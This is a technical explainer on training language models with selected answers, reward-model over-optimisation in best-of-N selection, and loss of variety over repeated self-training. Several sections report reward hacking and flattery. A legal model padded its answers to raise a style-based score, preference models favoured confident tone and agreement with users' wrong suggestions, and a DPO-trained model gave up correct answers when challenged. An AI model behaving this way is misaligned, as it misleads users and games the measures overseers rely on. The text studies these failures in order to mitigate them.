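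Discarding rejected answers also reduces variety. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two good ways, but only one appears among the selected answers. SFT makes that one more likely, which makes the other less likely to appear among the next candidates. A negative weight on a bad answer instead moves probability from it to all other answers, including good ones the model has not generated yet.

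### A fast start and then a plateau

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on mathematics problems, using a verifier to mark the final answers. At each step they drew 1,024 prompts from a collection of about 860,000, had the current model write four answers to each, and trained on the results. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch of answers. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and limits the ratio's effect on the update. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

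| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 steps and GRPO overtook it. Their final scores were within a point of each other. The model's entropy, which measures how varied its next-token choices are, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and RAFT++ slowed as entropy settled at a low level. When the researchers loosened the limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability, entropy stayed steadier and RAFT++ did better late in training. This supports their explanation that RAFT++ slowed because the model had stopped trying different lines of reasoning.

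They also found that REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, improved most when they removed the prompts on which every answer was wrong. GRPO ignores those prompts automatically because it gives answers a weight of zero when all their scores are identical. Wrong answers seem to help mainly when the model also has a right answer to the same prompt.

Variety does not always fall. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with 32 candidates at temperature 1.0 used about 12% more distinct word pairs than its starting checkpoint. With 8 candidates at temperature 0.7, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 25% to 23%. Those runs had only 10 to 18 rounds, and a model can keep a varied vocabulary while using fewer lines of reasoning, so the two results may not conflict.

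### A controlled comparison on counting problems

Chaudhry asked whether reinforcement learning does better because of its method or because it picks more useful prompts. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzles in which the model starts with a range of whole numbers, applies several filters and changes, and gives a result such as the count or the median. A verifier checked the answers. He registered his main comparisons and predictions before training, and ran each comparison three times. He gave rejection-sampling fine-tuning 27 tuning runs and GRPO none, so poor tuning of the simpler method could not explain a win for GRPO.

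Chaudhry used 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of 73 mixed problems that the starting model solved in some but not all of 8 attempts. For rejection sampling, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry trained on all the correct ones. Before this training, the starting model scored 67.3% on the test.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference |
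|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Chaudhry had predicted that rejection sampling would make up most of its disadvantage once it used the curated problems, but it did slightly worse on them than on the full mixed set. GRPO had more answers to learn from than rejection sampling on the curated problems, but it also did clearly better on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of answers.

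He then ran three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated problems, each using answers from the latest model. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points a score could change when he tested the same model on a different machine. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, from generating new answers 300 times instead of 3, or from a higher learning rate, and the experiment cannot separate these.

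Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the starting model scored 29.0%, the rejection-sampling models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Chaudhry's data selection probably contributed to this gap, because he kept every correct answer and so only 595 of the 7,961 examples in the mixed set came from hard problems. Limiting the number of answers per problem might have narrowed the gap, but he did not test this.

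This result looks very different from the near-tie that Xiong and colleagues found. Their version of RAFT generated new answers at every step and used thousands of times as many problems. Together, the two experiments suggest that fine-tuning on selected answers can come close to reinforcement learning if the model keeps generating new candidates, and that a single batch from the starting model is a poor substitute when the set of prompts is small.

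GRPO made the model more reliable on the first attempt, but did not enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model already solved 98% of a sample of test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### How much the selection stage adds before DPO

Developers can also follow rejection sampling with a method that uses the rejected answers. Aneesh and colleagues trained a model in three stages, first on Kimi K3's explanations, then on the model's own correct answers, and finally with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. They also trained a version without the middle stage to measure what that stage contributed.

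| Model | After teacher's explanations | All three stages | Without rejection sampling | Cost of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 42.8% | 37.1% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.0% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 0.8 points |

The difference between the models comes from how much they still had to learn. After the first stage, the smaller model was right in 16.6% of its attempts at the training reactions, and the larger one in 85.8%. Few reactions therefore gave the larger model both right and wrong answers to learn from. The researchers gave extra weight to the reactions it solved only some of the time, but the selection stage still added no measurable improvement. Developers would see this in a pilot run before paying for a full round.

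The full version also had more training, so the 5.7 points are not purely a benefit of selection. They also depend on the scoring rule. The smaller model sometimes gave its answer without closing its reasoning section, and when the researchers stopped counting those answers, the loss from skipping fell to 3.5 points.

As with the counting problems, training mostly made existing knowledge more reliable. Between the first stage and the last, the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy rose by about 13 points, while the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points.

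The DPO stage may have made the model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged, a side effect that a test of accuracy alone would not have shown. When the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, accuracy fell by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after rejection sampling and 9.2 after DPO.

### What carries over to preference models

The counting, chemistry and proof experiments, and those of Xiong and colleagues, all used verifiers. An answer that a verifier marks wrong is almost always wrong, but a preference model may give a good answer a low score only because it is short or plain. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model away from that answer, whereas RAFT would leave it out of the fine-tuning data.

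Near-ties make this worse. If four answers score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, GRPO gives the first a weight of 1.41 and the last −1.41, as if the gap were large. RAFT also trains on the first as if it were clearly the best, but it does not train against the last. Developers who use GRPO with a preference model can reduce the problem by dropping prompts whose answers have nearly equal scores.

Direct comparisons that use a preference model are fewer and older. Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on 100 prompts. People preferred RAFT's answers in 66 cases and PPO's in 14 when PPO had a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, RAFT led by only 44 to 32, which could be chance. The researchers had to train PPO with LoRA because of memory limits, while RAFT could change all the weights. PPO showed no sign of the large lead that GRPO had with a verifier,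 but these results don't show that RAFT is better.

Training on answers chosen by a preference model should also reduce variety, because the loss comes from training only on selected answers, regardless of what selects them. Variety may even fall faster than with a verifier, which at least accepts every correct approach. The benefit of fresh candidates is less certain. As the model improves, its new answers give the preference model better options to choose from, but they also look less and less like the answers it was trained to score.

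When a preference model scores the answers, one round of selection is a sensible first step. It needs little memory, and developers can read the training data before they use it, which is much harder when reinforcement learning generates new answers at every step. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger on tasks with a reliable verifier, especially when the model still fails on many of the harder prompts.

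## When high scores stop meaning good answers

A preference model's scores contain errors, and the highest of many scores usually belongs to an answer that the model has overrated. As the number of answers sampled per prompt (N) grows, the scores of the selected answers keep rising, but their real quality may stall or fall. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen within a single round, before any fine-tuning. Whether it does depends mostly on the quality of the highest-scoring answers, which a preference model's average accuracy barely measures.

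### Why the highest score overstates quality

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N selection to an auction. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, but tends to pay too much because the highest estimate is usually an overestimate. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 scores will then be about 2.5 points above the average score. Only half of that is real quality, and the rest is error. The real share of the gain is

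$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

With errors like these, a larger N still improves the selected answers, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls only if the errors are of a worse kind, for example if the preference model is least reliable on the answers it scores highest.

### The first systematic measurement

Plotting real quality against N would require people to judge a huge number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter preference model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller preference models on 90,000 of the pairs, used the smaller models to select answers, and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

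The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the largest possible KL divergence for each N. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would come at about 150 candidates, but 16 candidates would already give 90% of the greatest possible gain. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

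With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, following the formula *d*(α − β log *d*). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Larger preference models and more comparisons improved results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

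Gao and colleagues think that the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the comparison data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the preference model may give its highest scores to very long answers, even after extra length has stopped helping. Their experiment measures only the gap between a preference model and the gold model that labels its data. People's choices can also differ from what they want, and an experiment with a gold model cannot measure that difference.

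In a newer experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*) tested how much the number of comparisons matters. They trained preference models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They used each preference model to select from N answers per prompt, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any N. This peak rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the greatest possible gain by only about 40%.

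The same theory suggests that the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, so an N that worked with a well-trained preference model may be too large for one trained on much less data. Developers cannot use this to calculate a safe N, because they do not know how many of their comparisons are relevant to a particular prompt.

### Quality at each score rank

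To see exactly when quality falls, we can return to each answer's position *u* in the score ranking, from 0 to 1. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers at position *u*. The winner's position has density N*u*^(N−1), because any of the N candidates could win, and an answer at position *u* wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower. Multiplying by quality and adding up over all positions gives the expected quality of the selected answer:

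$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Gui and colleagues use this identity to diagnose preference models and credit the framework behind it to Khalaf and colleagues. The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change the result.

As N grows, the winner's position moves towards 1. About 63% of winners come from the top 1/N of positions, and about 95% from the top 3/N. With 64 candidates, most of the training data comes from the top 1.6% of answers the model could write. Answers in the middle almost never win, so their quality hardly matters.

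For example, suppose quality is the chance that an answer is correct. It rises steadily with score, as *Q*(*u*) = 0.4 + 0.4*u*, until *u* = 0.98. In the top 2% it drops to 0.3, perhaps because the preference model loves a certain kind of confident nonsense. The integral then works out as

$$V(N) = 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.98^N + \frac{0.4N}{N+1} \times 0.98^{N+1}$$

| N | Chance that the winner is from the faulty top 2% | Expected quality |
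|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.68 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.69 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.64 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.55 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.43 |

Answer quality peaks when the preference model picks from 6 candidates. With 25 or more, its pick is worse than a random choice. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem, because the model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one about 62% of the time, compared with about 64% without the fault.

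Gui and colleagues also prove that if *Q* rises with score all the way to the top, a larger N never lowers V(N). If *Q* rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak, so developers can stop at the first N where adding another candidate no longer raises V(N).

A test with few candidates per prompt cannot show that using more is safe. A fault in the highest-scoring 0.1% of answers affects about 0.4% of prompts with 4 candidates each and about 6% with 64. Developers should test with at least as many candidates as they plan to use.

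### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

A very high score can come from a good answer with a moderate scoring error or from a bad answer with a larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare extremely fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, whereas in a heavy-tailed one an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19.

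The table compares three error distributions. Good answers have a quality of 1, bad answers have a quality of 0, and both are equally common.

| Distribution of errors | Odds that an answer scoring 5 is good | Odds that an answer scoring 20 is good | What happens as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 90 to 1 | About 300 million to 1 | Quality keeps improving |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink at a constant rate | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Quality levels off |
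| Student's *t* with 3 degrees of freedom, with heavy tails | 2.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | Quality rises, then falls back towards the average |

When scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores become almost unrelated to quality as the number of samples, N, grows, so choosing the highest-scoring response becomes like choosing at random. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has this effect, although it may appear only at very large N.

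Selection can also do worse than random choice if the preference model scores bad answers less consistently than good ones. Suppose its errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. An answer that scores 5 is about 65 times more likely to be bad than good. In simulations of this kind, Gui and colleagues found a case where selection failed even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

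Measurements of real preference models have been fairly reassuring. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for extreme scores and found a pattern consistent with light tails. They also proved that if errors were heavy-tailed, a penalty on KL divergence would not reliably help, because a model could reach very high scores without being any better than the one it started from.

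### Tests on real preference models

Gui and colleagues tested 13 preference models on five kinds of task with checkable answers: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. Four language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of preference model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was better than average. The six exceptions all involved the Python programs.

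In one of these, the preference model Eurus-RM-7B did best with only 2 candidates, and the share of correct programs fell by 5.9 percentage points as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32. Three other preference models did worse than random choice from the start. With 32 candidates, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B were about 17 points worse, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron was 7.6 points worse. Using fewer candidates would not have made these three useful for code, so developers would need a different scorer.

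The researchers also produced a failure in mathematics by removing the question from the preference model's input. They took 256 answers to each of 500 problems and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu-3. When the model scored the answers without the question, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates per problem and had fallen by 6 points at 256. They found no clear fall in accuracy up to 256 candidates when the input included the question.

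When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual format of a user's message followed by a reply, the clear fall disappeared, so the missing question does not fully explain this result. The unfamiliar format probably contributed. Developers should therefore check that their scoring code uses the exact format the preference model was trained on, since a mistake there could make a good model fail.

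These tests suggest that over-optimisation is uncommon with 32 candidates or fewer, at least on tasks with clear answers. They do not cover essays, advice or conversation, where developers depend most on preference models and style can distort the models' scores more.

### What the errors look like in the text

A preference model sums up accuracy, tone, safety and much else in one score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this compression best preserves easily detected traits, such as length and politeness. A language model can also produce those traits more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

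Length is the most familiar example. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between score and length in a standard preference model, even though the model's training data had no explicit preference for long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that can raise a score.

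In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured several biases in five preference models, including the one at the top of RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with two correct versions, a concise one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older model did no better than guessing when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

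All five preference models favoured a confident tone, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Adding those words to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Selecting training answers with such a model teaches the language model to sound certain when it should not.

The preference models also favoured agreement with the user. The researchers took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models gave the wrong answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases, and the top RewardBench 2 model did so in 31%. The models also showed a smaller bias for or against the writing style of particular language models, with correlations that averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them.

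Training a model to raise a score that measures only style can make its answers less accurate. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on legal questions, with a score based on citation count, amount of legal jargon and answer length. The score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, which counted correct and incorrect answers, stayed close to zero. On 320 yes-or-no test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

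Most of that fall came from missing answers. The score rewarded length beyond the 256-token limit, so the model used all its tokens and usually had no room left for its final "yes" or "no". The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. The score was a simple formula that the researchers wrote themselves, so a real preference model would probably fail less severely. But the result is still a good reason to check that high-scoring responses answer the question.

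### Capping N

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the data for each task in half. If the top-scoring eighth of answers in one half was worse than average, they found the best number of candidates, N, for that half and used it on the other. Otherwise, they kept N at 32. Compared with always using 32, this method raised accuracy by 0.85 points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six that had failed.

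The overall gain is small because most combinations did not need a cap, so setting N separately for each type of prompt is better than using one low limit for everything. The method requires a set of answers that people or a verifier have marked. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the quality of the top answers did, so low accuracy on one type of prompt suggests that it may need a cap.

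Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer form of selection, which keeps each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ*r*), where *r* is its score. It selects at random when λ is 0 and almost always selects the highest-scoring candidate when λ is large. For the four answers about boiling an egg, which scored 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.6, a λ of 1 gives probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a rank-based version did about as well as the cap, with a gain of 9.2 points on the six failing combinations.

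A third option is to lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to the preference model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-N selection improved and then got worse as N grew, while selection with this adjustment kept improving. This supports the idea that unfamiliar answers cause much of the problem.

The effects of selection multiply across rounds, so capping selection within each round does not limit the total. If each model perfectly imitated the selected answers, three rounds of choosing from 16 candidates would have the same effect as one round of choosing from 4,096. Developers who run several rounds should therefore repeat the test on each new model's answers.

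### Combining preference models

Scoring answers with several preference models can reveal one model's mistakes if the others don't share them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small preference models on the same data with different random starting points. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

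Suppose three preference models score the correct answer, "About six minutes", at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and a friendly answer that wrongly says twelve minutes at 2.0, 1.9 and −0.5. The wrong answer ranks higher by average score, 1.13 to 1.0. The correct answer ranks higher if we use each answer's lowest score (0.9 to −0.5) or subtract half the variance of each answer's scores from its average (1.0 to 0.47).

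Coste and colleagues used a larger preference model as the gold standard and selected from up to 12,500 answers. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. With these noisy labels, averaging the scores of several preference models still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the models did not. Combining scores gave final gold scores up to about 75% higher than the average result from a single preference model with noisy labels, and up to about 30% higher with clean labels.

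None of these rules helps if all the preference models make the same mistake. If all three had rewarded the friendly tone, the wrong answer would have won every time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from independent errors shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preference models, so using four times as many models halves it.

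Experiments with less artificial data have found errors that all the models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human labels and found several faults that combining models did not prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of judges gave a smoother training signal than a single judge, but accuracy on school mathematics problems still collapsed late in training while the group's score kept rising. Developers are more likely to benefit from combining preference models with different base models and training data than from combining copies of the same model. They should also give disagreement more weight than a plain average does.

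### Correcting for length

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward to correct length bias can make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
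|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Expressions of doubt are easy to cut because they add length and preference models already give them lower scores. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed both effects.

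Some corrections also work on average but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers selection chooses between. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts scores for the overall relationship between length and score. On a set of chat prompts, it reduced the average strength of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer preference models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, the correction reduced one preference model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

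Fein and colleagues had more success by changing the preference model's internal calculations. They compared its representations of padded and concise answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated a score. With 64 candidates, this reduced the average strength of the correlation within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 on chat prompts. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique reduced the bias against expressions of doubt, but when it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with correct ones.

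Correcting for a bias doesn't necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length in DPO and similar methods did not reduce over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. After any correction, developers should use the new scores to select answers, then measure those answers' length, accuracy, confidence and agreement with users.

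### Grading the top-scored answers

All of these remedies depend on knowing whether the highest-scoring answers are good, and the most direct way to find out is to grade some. In the worked example, developers could generate 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then grade the top-scored answer and a random one for each prompt. About 43% of the top answers would be correct, compared with 59% of the random ones. That 16-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 10 points, so 400 graded answers would be enough to reveal the fault. If the 400 answers were instead all chosen at random, only about 8 would come from the faulty top 2%.

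To choose N, they can also grade the top-scoring answer among the first 4 candidates and among the first 16 for each prompt. This adds at most 400 answers to grade, and fewer if the same answer wins at more than one N. If quality rises from 1 to 4 candidates and then falls, they should use about 4 for that type of prompt. If it falls from the start, they need another scorer. Detecting differences of only a few points would require a much larger sample.

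The graders should not see the scores, and they need enough time to check facts. People who judge quickly may favor the same confident tone and neat formatting that the preference model scored too highly. Even careful reading can miss some errors. In the legal experiment, every case name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's test answers had a plausible form, so a grader would have had to look up each case to know whether it existed. Developers can also use the graded answers to retrain the preference model, which reduces its scoring errors.

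## Repeated rounds: lost variety, uneven skills and inherited traits

Developers usually run several rounds, with each new model writing the candidate answers for the next, so small effects of selection add up. In theory, repeated selection raises the average score until only the highest-scoring kind of answer is left. Real data, verifiers and a mix of preferences can help keep the answers varied. But traits that nothing selects for have mostly stayed the same or faded in experiments.

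### How selection compounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what this loop does to a model. In each round, the model writes K answers to a prompt and one of them goes into the training data. The choice is partly random, as in the softer selection that Khalaf and colleagues studied, and an answer's chance is proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is its reward. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model reproduces the distribution of picked answers perfectly. When K is very large, the new probability of an answer is then

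$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\, \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ under } p_t}$$

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by *e* to the power of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model writes three types of answer, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying these by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to about 2.15. Dividing each by that total gives the first-round probabilities in the table.

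| Round | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | Variance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 1.85 | 0.16 |

The variance rises in the first round, when the three types become more evenly mixed, and then falls towards zero. A developer who measured variety after one round could therefore conclude that selection was increasing it.

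Ferbach and colleagues prove that the long-run result is the same for any K of 2 or more. In each round, the average of *e*^*r* rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

The gain depends on how much the answers still differ in reward. It stops only when all the answers have the same reward, which must be the highest the first model could reach.

A small K slows the process, because no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one round. With two candidates, the best type in the example goes from 10% to 16% after one round, instead of 34%. Ordinary best-of-N selection is much faster because it always keeps the top answer. With 16 candidates, the best type would make up 81% of the training data after one round, nearly as much as after three rounds of the softer rule with unlimited candidates.

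The result also connects repeated SFT with reinforcement learning, which often maximises the average reward minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times *e*^(*r*/β). After *t* rounds of selection with many candidates, the multiplier is *e*^(*tr*), so *t* rounds have the same effect as setting β = 1/*t*. Each extra round therefore lets the model move further from its starting point, even if the developers never change a setting.

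In theory, answers that share the highest reward keep their original proportions. If the 10% with reward 2 were 6% short answers and 4% long ones, the final model would write 60% short answers and 40% long ones. But preference models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. If a compliment added only 0.1 to the reward, its odds would rise by about 11% per round and would be 2.7 times as high after ten rounds.

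Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 images and then trained on a selected 2,500 of them. When selection favoured images that a classifier recognised as airplanes, the model collapsed to generating airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, selection favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, since the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. In a chat model, the prompts largely fix the topics, so a similar loss of variety would be more likely to show up in tone, structure or approach.

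### What reference data guarantees

The usual remedy is to add reference data to every round, such as human-written answers or answers from the first model. If λ is the ratio of selected to reference data, the training mix becomes

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, p_t^{\text{selected}}$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove two things about a loop that starts from the reference distribution. The average of *e*^*r* stays above its starting value, so selection still helps. And if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model never moves further from the reference than

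$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\log\left(1 - \lambda (K-1)\right)$$

This guarantee holds for any number of rounds, provided that selected answers make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates per prompt. With four candidates, a 10% share of selected answers limits the divergence to 0.41 nats and a 20% share limits it to 1.39 nats. At 25%, the guarantee no longer applies. With 16 candidates, the share must stay below 6.25%, which is too low for most pipelines.

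A larger share isn't necessarily harmful, though. If half the data in the earlier example came from the reference, the three types would settle at about 34%, 22% and 44%, even with unlimited candidates. The average reward would more than double, from 0.50 to 1.10, and the lowest-scoring type could not fall below 30%. In the image experiment with classifier confidence, the classes stayed roughly equal when two-thirds of the training images were real, and the average reward rose before levelling off.

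The reference data has to contain the variety that developers want to keep. If every human-written answer in it has the same format, the mix will preserve only that format. Llama 2 lost skills such as rhyming when Meta trained it only on the latest round's answers, which suggests that data from earlier rounds can also serve as a reference.

### Model collapse without selection

Variety can also disappear when developers train on everything a model writes, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a model uses a certain idiom in one answer out of 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it, in which case the next model will probably use it even less. These losses come from limited samples and imperfect copying, and they add up over many rounds. Repeated selection, by contrast, would narrow the answers even with unlimited data and perfect copying.

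In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own text, starting from a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model's predictions of real test text got worse with every generation from the first to the fifth.

Several earlier studies on preventing collapse found that error stays bounded when developers add synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing it. Selection by a verifier can also prevent collapse. Other theoretical work found that collapse can persist unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. These results may be compatible, because an error that stays bounded can still be larger than the error from real data alone.

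Ferbach and colleagues also prove stability for training on mixtures of real and unselected synthetic data. An earlier proof covered mixtures with less than one-third synthetic data. Theirs allows any share, provided that the best model of the type being trained fits the real data closely enough. The larger the synthetic share, the closer the fit has to be.

Self-training can help for a few rounds before it starts to do harm. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed this in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* using linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs, but has too few examples to copy that predecessor exactly. With twice as many weights as examples, each round halves the error inherited from the noisy labels and previous models but adds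 some new error.

Each fit also loses part of the real signal. If the inputs vary 25 times as much in the signal's direction as elsewhere, 96% of the signal survives each fit and 82% is left after five. If they vary only twice as much, 67% survives each fit and 13% is left after five. When some directions vary more than others, the total error can therefore fall at first and then rise, and the best time to stop is just before it rises. The analysis involves no selection and no language model, so developers cannot use it to decide how many rounds to run, but it shows how copying alone can preserve strong patterns and erase weak ones.

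If a model gets worse after several rounds of training on its own text, the cause may be the extra training rather than the text, because any further training changes a model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a control in which a second copy of the starting model trains for the same number of rounds, with the same settings and number of tokens, but on new real text each time. Any difference between the two final models then comes from the source of the text.

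### Strong skills improve while weak ones decline

An average score can hide the damage from self-generated data. Luo and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called DINA, which estimates a student's skills from their right and wrong answers. A language model labelled each question with the skills needed to solve it. DINA assumes that a model being tested answers correctly 90% of the time if it has all the required skills and 10% of the time if it lacks any of them. From many answers, it estimates the probability that the model has mastered each skill.

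After training on synthetic questions in the style of GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got better at some skills it was already good at, including handling data and money problems, and worse at some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. A similar pattern appeared on harder mathematics and science tests. In the main experiment, adding this kind of synthetic data changed the model's overall GSM8K score only from 78.3% to 78.0%, so a developer looking at the total would have seen little sign of these shifts.

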